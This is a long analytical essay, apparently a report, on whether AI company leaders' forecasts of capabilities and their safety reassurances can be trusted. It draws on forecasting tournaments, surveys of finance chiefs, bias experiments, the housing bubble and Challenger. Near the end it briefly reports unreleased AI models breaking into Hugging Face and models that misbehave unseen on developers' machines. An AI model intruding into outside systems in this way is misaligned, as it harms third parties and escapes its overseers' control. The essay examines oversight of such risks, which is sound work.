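The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were far too low on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have produced only about $19 billion.

The forecasts were less accurate on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework rates its models' risk in several areas, and the survey asked how likely each rating was to rise during the year. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove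 much, but the largest error was underestimating AI on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the area where a mistake could kill the most people.

AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and social media. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They mostly underestimated progress, even though most people would probably have called them believers in the hype. Those who expected such machines by 2030 also did about as well on the one-year questions as those who expected them later, so forecasters' long-run views were a poor guide to their short-run accuracy.

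The second group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the panel from April and May 2026. One question was about a measure from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

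The panel's long-range forecasts are much further from those of company leaders. Altman said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists at some point before 2100. If that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. LEAP's definition requires AGI to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Altman might have something easier in mind, but the gap is still about two decades, and it won't be clear for some time who was closer.

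### Two scorecards that disagree

Taylor's review found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. In October 2026, Todd looked back at the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. By his account, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, "and only a little". A listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

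Much of the disagreement comes from whom they scored. Taylor marked eleven forecasts about 2025, of which eight overestimated what would happen and only one, her own, underestimated it. Only two of the eleven, Musk's and Amodei's, came from the heads of major AI developers. Several came from enthusiasts on social media, including one who thought an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor points out that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to think AI will be impressive soon. The majority, who expect little, don't usually post about it.

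Sorting forecasts by the year they were about, as Taylor does, also hides underestimates. In 2022, the experts forecast that AI would reach Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2030, but it did so in July 2025. A reviewer who looks up predictions about 2025 will find the ones that were too early but miss this one, because it is filed under 2030.

Todd's choices lean the other way, towards making forecasters look too slow. His period begins in the spring of 2025 and covers unusually fast progress, and many of his questions are about benchmarks. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, people in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Scoring mostly benchmark forecasts will therefore tend to make forecasters look too slow, while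 scoring mostly claims about jobs may have the opposite effect. Revenue is an exception, since it beat nearly everyone's forecasts. Todd also had a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility and critics had accused him of believing chief executives' hype. To his credit, he publishes his own misses. For example, he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

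The two reviewers also score differently. Taylor marks a forecast when its deadline passes, so Amodei's 90% forecast counted as false in September 2025. Todd asks how far off it was, and a six-month forecast that comes true in 18 months fits his rule exactly. Both methods are reasonable, but scoring by deadlines alone can be misleading. In 2024 the commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, and it earns a Brier score of 0.36. Anyone who had said 1% would have earned a better score of 0.0001. But AI seems to have solved such a problem less than nine months after McLau's deadline, which would make the researchers who said 2054 wrong by 28 years. For someone preparing for a dangerous capability, McLau's mistake would have been much less harmful than theirs.

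### Correcting the dates

If a forecaster's errors mostly run in one direction, a listener can correct for them. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large building projects run late and over budget, developed a method for this called reference class forecasting, using ideas from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster ignores the details that make a project seem special, looks at how far similar past projects overran, and assumes that the new one will fall in the same range. For British rail projects in 2004, this meant adding 40% to the budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance.

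The equivalent for AI is to divide how long a capability took by how long the speaker said it would take. Few of the leaders' forecasts are clear enough to use.

| Forecast | Stated time | Actual time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019: a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | 20 months | first paid rides after 74 months | more than 3.7 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | up to 6 months | 14 to 18 months | 2.3 to 3 |
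| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | 12 months | about 14 months (if the Millennium result holds up) | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern (a goal, by its own measure) | 11 months | about 11 months | 1 |

Without Musk, the ratios run from 1 to 3, the same as Todd's rule of thumb. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months after October 2025. Multiplying those 29 months by the ratios gives 29 to 87 months, or a range from March 2028 to January 2033.

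But a range based on three cases is very rough, and the right correction may be to add a fixed delay rather than multiply. If something forecast to take six months takes 18, it took three times as long, but also one year longer. The two corrections give similar results for short forecasts, but for OpenAI's 2028 goal, multiplying by three gives 2033 and adding a year gives March 2029. There are few long forecasts to test which correction works better. The best available is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI improves extremely fast. Todd cites its creators' estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as they described, which means they have taken about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. That is some reason to think long forecasts need a smaller multiplier than short ones, although the scenario's creators don't run an AI company.

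Choosing the reference class also takes judgement. It makes little sense to correct Amodei's software forecasts using Musk's robotaxi forecasts, because robotaxis depend on traffic and regulators as well as on the technology. Forecasts about what AI can do inside a software company seem to form one class, and forecasts about how quickly the rest of the economy will change seem to form another. Altman admits that he and his peers expected those wider changes too soon.

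Flyvbjerg's method lets the user decide how cautious to be. A railway planner worried about running out of money uses the pessimistic end of the range. For someone preparing safeguards, the main risk is running out of time, so the early end matters most. In Todd's rule, the early end is the date the leader gave. It makes sense to expect the capability after that date but to have the safeguards ready by then.

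### How far the premise holds

Company leaders seem to predict that capabilities will arrive sooner than they do. Every dated forecast here that clearly missed was too early. Musk has been making forecasts about driverless cars that are far too early for years. Amodei's one forecast that can be measured well was too early by a factor of two or three. OpenAI and Schmidt were nearly on time, although OpenAI scored its own forecast.

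This conclusion is weaker than the common belief that the leaders' forecasts are worthless. It also rests on a handful of cases, nearly all with horizons of two years or less. The dates in the forecasts that matter most, about powerful AI and superintelligence, are only beginning to arrive. Where forecasts can be compared, the leaders' errors were small compared with other people's, and an expert panel's dates would usually have been less accurate than theirs.

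## Deciding how far a forecasting record carries over to safety judgements

If a leader's capability forecasts come true in about twice the stated time, that record is relevant to the same leader's claim that a model is safe only if people who misjudge one subject tend to misjudge others. There seems to be no study of this among AI company leaders. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments and a long survey of companies' finance chiefs.

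### Good forecasters usually stay good

Researchers often measure how far skill persists by the correlation between people's results on two sets of questions. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of results line up perfectly, and 0 means that they don't rise and fall together. At values between 0 and 1, part of a person's lead or deficit carries over. If the correlation is 0.4, people who score one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) below average on one set typically score 0.4 standard deviations below average on the other.

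Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which scored volunteers' forecasts of world events in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) randomly split the questions that each of 515 project forecasters had answered into two halves. Forecasters' accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other.

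That is a generous test, because both halves come from the same period. The correlations between forecasters' ranks in one season and the next were 0.37 and 0.44. Correlations were similar in a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Among 326 volunteers, the correlation between accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve and on the remaining 94 was 0.36. Among 547 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, it was 0.54.

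A forecasting record predicts later accuracy if it is long enough. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, past performance predicted accuracy better than intelligence tests and knowledge quizzes after about 20 questions. The Good Judgment Project used more than 100 questions a season to identify its superforecasters, the top 2%. No AI company leader has made nearly that many forecasts clear enough to score.

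Atanasov and Himmelstein compared other ways of spotting a good forecaster. The table shows the size of each one's correlation with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, ignoring its sign. For the first three, they measured the habit on one half of a person's questions and accuracy on the other.

| Sign of a good forecaster | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
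| Changes forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changes forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Scores well on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Knows a lot about politics | 0.10 |
| Has an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rates own expertise highly | 0.00 |

Listeners can look for some of these signs in a leader before any forecast resolves. A leader who moves a date by a few months as evidence comes in is behaving like the better forecasters. The last row is a reason not to be impressed by a leader's claims of expertise. But the tournament's questions were about politics, and people may judge their own expertise better when they build the thing they are forecasting.

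Himmelstein later led the development of a Forecasting Proficiency Test, which can be given to people outside a tournament. It combines real forecasting questions with reasoning tasks, such as continuing a pattern or revising a probability in light of new information. The scores account for more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere, and the reasoning tasks alone account for about 40%. The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than at telling excellent ones from competent ones.

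All this research was done in conditions that help forecasting accuracy persist. The Good Judgment Project's questions typically stayed open for less than three months, a leaderboard showed forecasters how they were doing, and they competed on the same kind of question throughout. A leader's capability forecasts and safety reassurances are about different things, and many of the reassurances are never scored.

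### Skill carries over less well to a new subject

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts in a 2005 book. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein's summary of his results, experts who were well calibrated on short-term questions also tended to be well calibrated on long-term ones, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation between calibration inside and outside an expert's specialty was 0.39. A forecasting record therefore keeps some, but not all, of its value when the subject changes.

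Tetlock also found that the more famous experts were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. He measured fame by how often they advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews. AI company leaders spend much of their time in similar ways. The correlation doesn't show which came first. Attention may make people overconfident, or journalists may prefer to call people who sound sure.

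Forecasts about AI are a harder test of whether general forecasting skill carries over. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how AI systems would score on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

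The superforecasters had earned their title with excellent records on other subjects, but no one could have told from those records that they would keep making the same error about AI. Similarly, a leader with a good record of forecasting capabilities may still make a consistent error in their safety reassurances.

### Finance chiefs and their own projects

Unlike tournament forecasters, the finance executives surveyed for *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) helped to run companies. Most were chief financial officers of mid-size and large American companies. Quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011 collected their forecasts of the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares.

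The executives gave three numbers:

- the return they expected;
- a low figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would be lower;
- a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would be higher.

The low and high figures form an 80% range, so if the executives were well calibrated, the actual return would fall inside their ranges about 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so only 36% of the time.

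The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Judging by returns since 1950, it should have been about 42 points wide, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that large. They gave wider ranges when markets were turbulent, but still not wide enough. In the more turbulent half of the quarters, the return fell inside the range only 23% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the executives gave narrow ranges for the stock market because they were bad at estimating numbers. They asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives guessed between 19 and 21. Those who guessed badly were no more likely to give narrow ranges for the stock market.

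The market did worse than the executives' ranges in 30.5% of cases and better in 33.2%. The executives resembled Inge, the imaginary forecaster who was too sure of herself, more than Omar, who always expected too much. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analysed 14,800 forecasts from the same kind of executive and found no systematic bias in the returns they expected, only ranges that were far too narrow.

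Ben-David and colleagues then tested whether the habit extended to the executives' own companies. In one 2007 survey, they asked executives for the same three numbers about the return on the investments their company was making that year. Among 331 executives, those whose stock market ranges were one standard deviation narrower than their peers' also gave ranges for their own projects that were about 0.42 standard deviations narrower. Among the 214 most involved in investment decisions, the figure was about 0.45.

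This is probably the best evidence that executives who are overconfident about something outside the company are also overconfident about the company's own work. But the researchers couldn't see how the projects turned out, so they know the ranges were narrow but don't know how often they were wrong. The two questions also had the same format and came in the same survey, and some executives may give narrow ranges to any question without acting on them at work.

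The result also concerns how sure the executives were, not how optimistic they were. It doesn't show that people who expect too much of the stock market also expect too much of their own projects. Such a finding would be a closer parallel to an AI leader who predicts capabilities too early and might also be too hopeful about safeguards.

The difference between finance chiefs and chief executives seems unimportant here. In a Japanese study that Ben-David and colleagues cite, researchers asked chief executives similar questions about the stock market, and the return again fell inside the 80% range only about 36% of the time.

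Executives learn from their forecasting mistakes when they can see them. Boutros and colleagues found that after the stock market landed outside the range an executive had forecast, the executive's next ranges were considerably wider. Executives find out within a year whether a market forecast was wrong. A leader who is too sure that a safeguard will work may not find out unless someone attacks the safeguard.

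### A tournament about threats to humanity

Researchers have also tried to link short-term accuracy directly to judgements about catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed new forecasting tournaments that would keep scoring people on short-term questions and also help settle arguments about dangers decades away. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, followed that plan. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* is the main source for the results so far.

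The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on the threats in question. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the experts typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them while discussing the questions, first with others of their own type and later in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

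*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that after four months of discussion neither group had persuaded the other much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In four of the AI questions, progress was much faster than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

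| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly, but the experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to what happened. On climate technology both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. For direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and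 the experts $3.50.

The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute also reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend.

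The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so better forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than worse ones. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views of long-term risk are most credible.

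The experts were less wrong about AI progress, which is some reason to trust them more about AI risk when they make incapability claims, since those claims turn out to be false when people underestimate AI. But the four AI results are not independent, because all of them depended largely on how quickly language models improved after 2022. A forecaster who misjudged that would probably have got all four wrong.

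### What a correlation near zero can show

The tournament's result is good evidence against a strong link between short-term accuracy and either optimism or pessimism about long-term risk, but a weak link could have gone unnoticed. If all 169 participants counted towards the result, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. A score on 38 questions also depends partly on luck, which makes a weak link harder to detect. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is within that margin.

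Good forecasters may still be better at judging risk, despite this result. The institute could compare people's forecasting accuracy only with the size of their risk estimates, because nobody knows yet which estimates are right. If the true risk of some disaster is 5%, two good forecasters might put it at 4% and 6%, and two bad ones at 1% and 9%. Each pair averages 5%, so skill does not correlate with the size of the estimate, even though the good forecasters are much closer to the truth.

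The comparison is also weak evidence about how much to trust people with very poor records, such as Musk's on driverless cars, because it was made among fairly good forecasters. The organisers picked superforecasters for their accuracy and experts for their knowledge, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

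The participants were not company leaders either. They were estimating dangers to the whole world by 2100, while a leader is often vouching for the company's own product this year. Most of them had no product to sell, so their answers would not show the effect of an incentive that distorts both a leader's capability forecasts and safety reassurances. Leaders also have private information, which may be better on some subjects than on others, so a leader who is a poor judge of what AI will do in three years could still be a good judge of whether last month's safety tests went well.

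Karger and colleagues also found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. The researchers think people may look harder for evidence that supports their existing view when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. This explanation could apply equally to people who are confident about AI. If so, a leader's dated forecasts may be more careful than the same leader's claims about safeguards that nobody can check.

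More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute will then be able to test whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate view risk differently from those whose forecasts weren't, although it will still have to wait for evidence about the risks themselves.

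### Overconfidence and incentives lead to different corrections

A leader's bad forecasts could come from general overconfidence or from a bias towards claims that benefit the leader. Either could also affect safety reassurances, but a listener should correct for them differently.

The finance chiefs are good evidence that a general habit of overconfidence exists. Most of them gave a narrow range in a survey about the stock market, though they had nothing obvious to gain by doing so. A leader with this habit will be too sure about many things, including dangers. The remedy is to treat the leader's probabilities as less extreme and date ranges as wider, without shifting the estimates towards safety or danger.

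If an incentive biases statements, it should push them in a particular direction. Forecasting a capability early can attract investors, and saying that safeguards are nearly ready can calm customers and legislators. Listeners can correct for this by moving their estimate away from the answer that benefits the speaker. They also have to consider each kind of statement separately, because the incentive to exaggerate what a model can do may be stronger or weaker than the incentive to exaggerate how safe it is.

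Choosing a different remedy can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months, and a leader gives an 80% range of 12 to 18 months for finishing a safeguard.

| How the listener reads the range | Corrected 80% range | Chance that the safeguard is late |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is overconfident, so the range should be three times as wide | 6 to 24 months | 10% |
| The leader is biased towards early dates, so they should be doubled | 24 to 36 months | 90% |

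The threefold widening comes from the stock market survey, and the doubling is a little less than the error in Amodei's forecast about code. Neither measures how leaders forecast safeguards. A listener who knows only that a leader is "unreliable" can't tell which row to use.

The leaders' scored forecasts look more like the second row. Every clear miss was too early, whereas overconfidence alone would have produced misses in both directions, as it did among the finance chiefs. Incentives could explain this pattern, but some leaders may instead be enthusiasts who expect all technology, including safeguards, to arrive sooner than it does. The experts in the tournament expected too much of climate technology, and many of them probably had nothing to gain from it.

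One way to tell these causes apart is to check the leader's predictions on subjects where they have nothing to gain. A leader who is also too sure about elections or other companies' products is probably overconfident in general. If the leader is well calibrated on those subjects and too early only in predicting the company's own products, a more likely explanation is an incentive, or perhaps an attachment to the work.

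When judging general overconfidence, a listener should usually give a leader's own record less weight than the record of executives as a group. The correlation of about 0.4 among finance chiefs reflects which of them were more overconfident than their peers, but almost all of them were overconfident. If a leader says a safeguard has only a 5% chance of failing, a listener should suspect that the figure is too low even if the leader has never made a bad forecast. If the leader has a poor record, the listener has reason to raise the estimate somewhat further.

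A good record on capabilities is less reassuring than it seems when incentives bias a leader's claims. A leader who cares about reputation has a reason to be careful with forecasts that people will check, but much less reason to be careful with claims about safeguards that people can't check. A leader could forecast capabilities accurately for years and still be consistently too optimistic about safety.

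## Separating inside knowledge from motivated belief

A leader's optimism about safety may come from evidence that outsiders haven't seen or from a wish to believe what suits the company. The public statement can be identical in both cases, so listeners need more than the statement to tell which it is.

### What insiders know

Insiders can see models their company has not released. In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Anyone who judged the two companies' safety claims by their public products was therefore leaving out their more powerful models.

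Insiders also know how the testing went. A company may report that a model passed a test, but its staff know how often the model failed first and whether anyone changed the test in between. They can also read the incident logs. When unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, there was a victim outside the company who could report it. If a model misbehaves only on its developer's own machines, the public will probably not hear about it unless an employee speaks up.

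Company leaders know how much computing power the next model will get and when training will start. This helps them forecast capabilities a year or so ahead, since they are partly describing their own schedule. It helps them much less in predicting safety, because they can't tell from a chip order whether a safeguard will hold.

Inside knowledge makes a reassurance more believable only if the leader would have said something different after seeing worse evidence. Even a sincere leader might have given the same reassurance in that case.

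### How a sincere insider can go wrong

Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching the conclusion one has reason to want. It can begin with what people look for. A manager who hopes a model is safe may ask staff for evidence that it is. They find plenty, but nobody spends as long looking for evidence that it isn't, so the resulting file can mislead even if everything in it is true.

People also tend to demand more proof of unwelcome results than of welcome ones. Suppose a safety test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. If staff run it once, a safe model passes 80% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, so a safe model is four times as likely to pass. Now suppose staff accept the first pass, but suspect a fault in the test after a failure and run it up to two more times. If the errors in each run are independent, a safe model passes 99% of the time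 and a dangerous one 49%, so a safe model is only about twice as likely to pass. Staff can truthfully tell their chief executive that the model passed, and the chief executive can truthfully tell the public, but the pass is much weaker evidence than either audience is likely to think.

Finally, leaders have to argue for their company's position, and arguing for a position makes people believe it. Researchers have shown this by randomly assigning people a side to argue, so their earlier opinions can't explain the result.

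Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident. In each pair, one student played an injured plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other played the defendant. Before they bargained, each student guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and accurate guesses earned a reward. Among pairs given no special instructions, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average. The judge had awarded only $30,560. More than a third of these pairs failed to settle, although delay cost both sides money.

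Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of such experiments and concluded that the gap comes from people evaluating information selectively. They also reported evidence of bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so the bias isn't limited to students in experiments.

Even people who regularly argue for views they don't hold can be swayed by the side they are assigned. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitive debaters at four international tournaments. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and randomly assigned each team to support or oppose it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true. On average, proposers gave claims that helped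 their side about 7 percentage points more probability than opposers gave the same claims. Proposers were also about 6 points more confident than opposers that the proposing side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly close either gap. At two of the tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also raised the prize for an accurate answer from 5 euros to 50 and found no clear effect. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much about which side would win. The debaters had some reason to believe their own case, because judges gave higher scores to those whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. If the same is true of people raising money for AI companies, investors may tend to back the leaders who have most thoroughly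 convinced themselves.

A role may bias people's beliefs even without a motive. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case and then predict the result. More than half of those assigned to the government's side predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those assigned to the other side. Most had learned their role less than an hour before. In some classes, half the students saw a reminder to answer as neutral observers, which made no detectable difference. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because other research has found that the bias outlasts the role and any reason to favour that side. An AI executive who sells every share and resigns might therefore still believe the company's case.

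These experiments don't measure how biased chief executives are. The 7-point gap among debaters is fairly small, and because it is the distance between two opposing sides, each side had probably moved only about half that far from a neutral view. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that their effects were on average about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Chief executives might be more biased than the debaters, because they have argued one side for years with far more money at stake. But they also chose their side, often because they already believed in it, and researchers can't randomly assign people to run companies like Anthropic to separate that earlier belief from the effect of the job.

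Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Participants in an earlier bargaining experiment who had learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. When Babcock and colleagues did this with half their pairs, the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to about $4,700, and only 4% of those pairs failed to settle. An interviewer could use the same method by asking a leader to name the most likely ways the company's safeguards would fail. A specific answer would suggest the leader had at least looked for evidence on the other side, although a well-coached leader could prepare one.

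### Bankers who bought houses

People who give false reassurances may have talked themselves into believing them, or they may be lying. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines which was true of the people who turned American mortgages into securities before the financial crisis. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano, who worked on such deals at the insurer AIG, said it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario that would result in AIG losing even $1 on them. Someone might have said this because they believed it, or because they saw the crash coming and wanted to keep the business going.

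Those two people would have treated their own homes differently. A banker who expects house prices to collapse has good reason to sell a second home, or at least not to buy one, whatever he tells his clients. His employer doesn't pay him to buy a second home, so the purchase is better evidence of his beliefs than anything he says at work.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitization industry's largest conference in 2006. They chose mid-level managers because they priced the securities and were closer to the mortgages than top executives. For comparison, they sampled 400 analysts who covered the shares of companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. They used public records to identify the homes each person had bought and sold.

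| | Securitization managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one in 2005 (per 100 homeowners) | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it in 2005 (per 100 homeowners) | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Estimated return on homes and cash, 2000 to 2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have bought less than the other groups and sold more, but they bought more and sold less. After adjusting for age and how many homes people already owned, the difference in purchases between managers and analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between managers and lawyers could have been. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than in New York.

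Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities for investment firms. Managers at the firms that fared worst in the crisis also did worse with their homes than those at the firms that fared best. So the managers with the most to gain from optimism about housing seem to have been the most optimistic.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy" because people buy houses to live in and bankers had large bonuses to spend. Cheng and colleagues had anticipated some of this, so they concentrated on second homes and moves to more expensive ones, and included analysts, whose incomes also rose in the boom, for comparison. They also found little sign that the managers spent more cautiously relative to their income, as people might if they expected their bonuses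 to disappear. But the researchers couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some managers could have bought houses while betting against the housing market elsewhere.

The study concerns house prices in general, and a banker could have been sincere about those while knowing that particular mortgages were terrible. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which issuers called their own mortgage securities garbage. Staff at an AI company could likewise know one model had failed an important test and still sincerely believe the company would get the risk under control.

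Cheng and colleagues did not find out why the managers missed the crash. Bad incentives may have distorted their beliefs, or even someone who weighed the evidence fairly may have been unable to identify the bubble. In either case, the managers' sincerity did not protect the people who relied on them. A listener who decides that an AI leader is honest still has to ask whether the leader would have noticed a problem.

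### Managers and engineers at NASA

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one.

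Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The managers' figure implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights, while the engineers' figure implied about 22%. The programme eventually flew 135 times and lost two shuttles, about one per 68 flights.

Feynman also found managers lowering their standards of proof. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case eroding a third of a seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times that deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something was wrong that nobody understood. As successful flights accumulated, officials came to treat the damage as acceptable.

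Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's success, so that it would keep funding them. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would suggest that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

Senior managers could have been sincerely wrong because they were removed from the work. Engineers handled the damaged seals, while the managers mostly read summaries, and each person who shortens a report can drop a caveat. Managers also had to defend the programme to Congress, and the debating experiments suggest that this would have made them more confident in it. An AI company's chief executive is in a similar position, because other people run the tests and the chief executive explains the results to investors and legislators.

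But people close to the work can also be too optimistic. Feynman reported that engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of a main engine failing at 1 in 300, while engineers at the company that made the engines said 1 in 10,000. The mortgage managers also worked closely with what they misjudged, but they had spent years watching house prices rise. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals. Being close to the work probably helps most when the work produces failures that people can see. Staff who test AI models see many such failures, so their opinions deserve particular attention when they differ from the chief executive's.

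### Comparing private actions with public words

The housing study worked because a crash would hurt anyone who owned a house. AI leaders' shareholdings are a much worse test of what they believe. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone can still profit from keeping shares in the other 90% of cases, and selling would not protect that person in the 10%. Leaders may also sell for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting all their wealth in one company.

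How a company uses its own models is more informative. If a leader says safeguards can control a model, an outsider could ask whether staff let the model work unsupervised on the company's own network, where a failure would hurt the company first. If staff keep it away from sensitive systems, the leader may be less confident than their public statements suggest. However, outsiders seldom see these arrangements.

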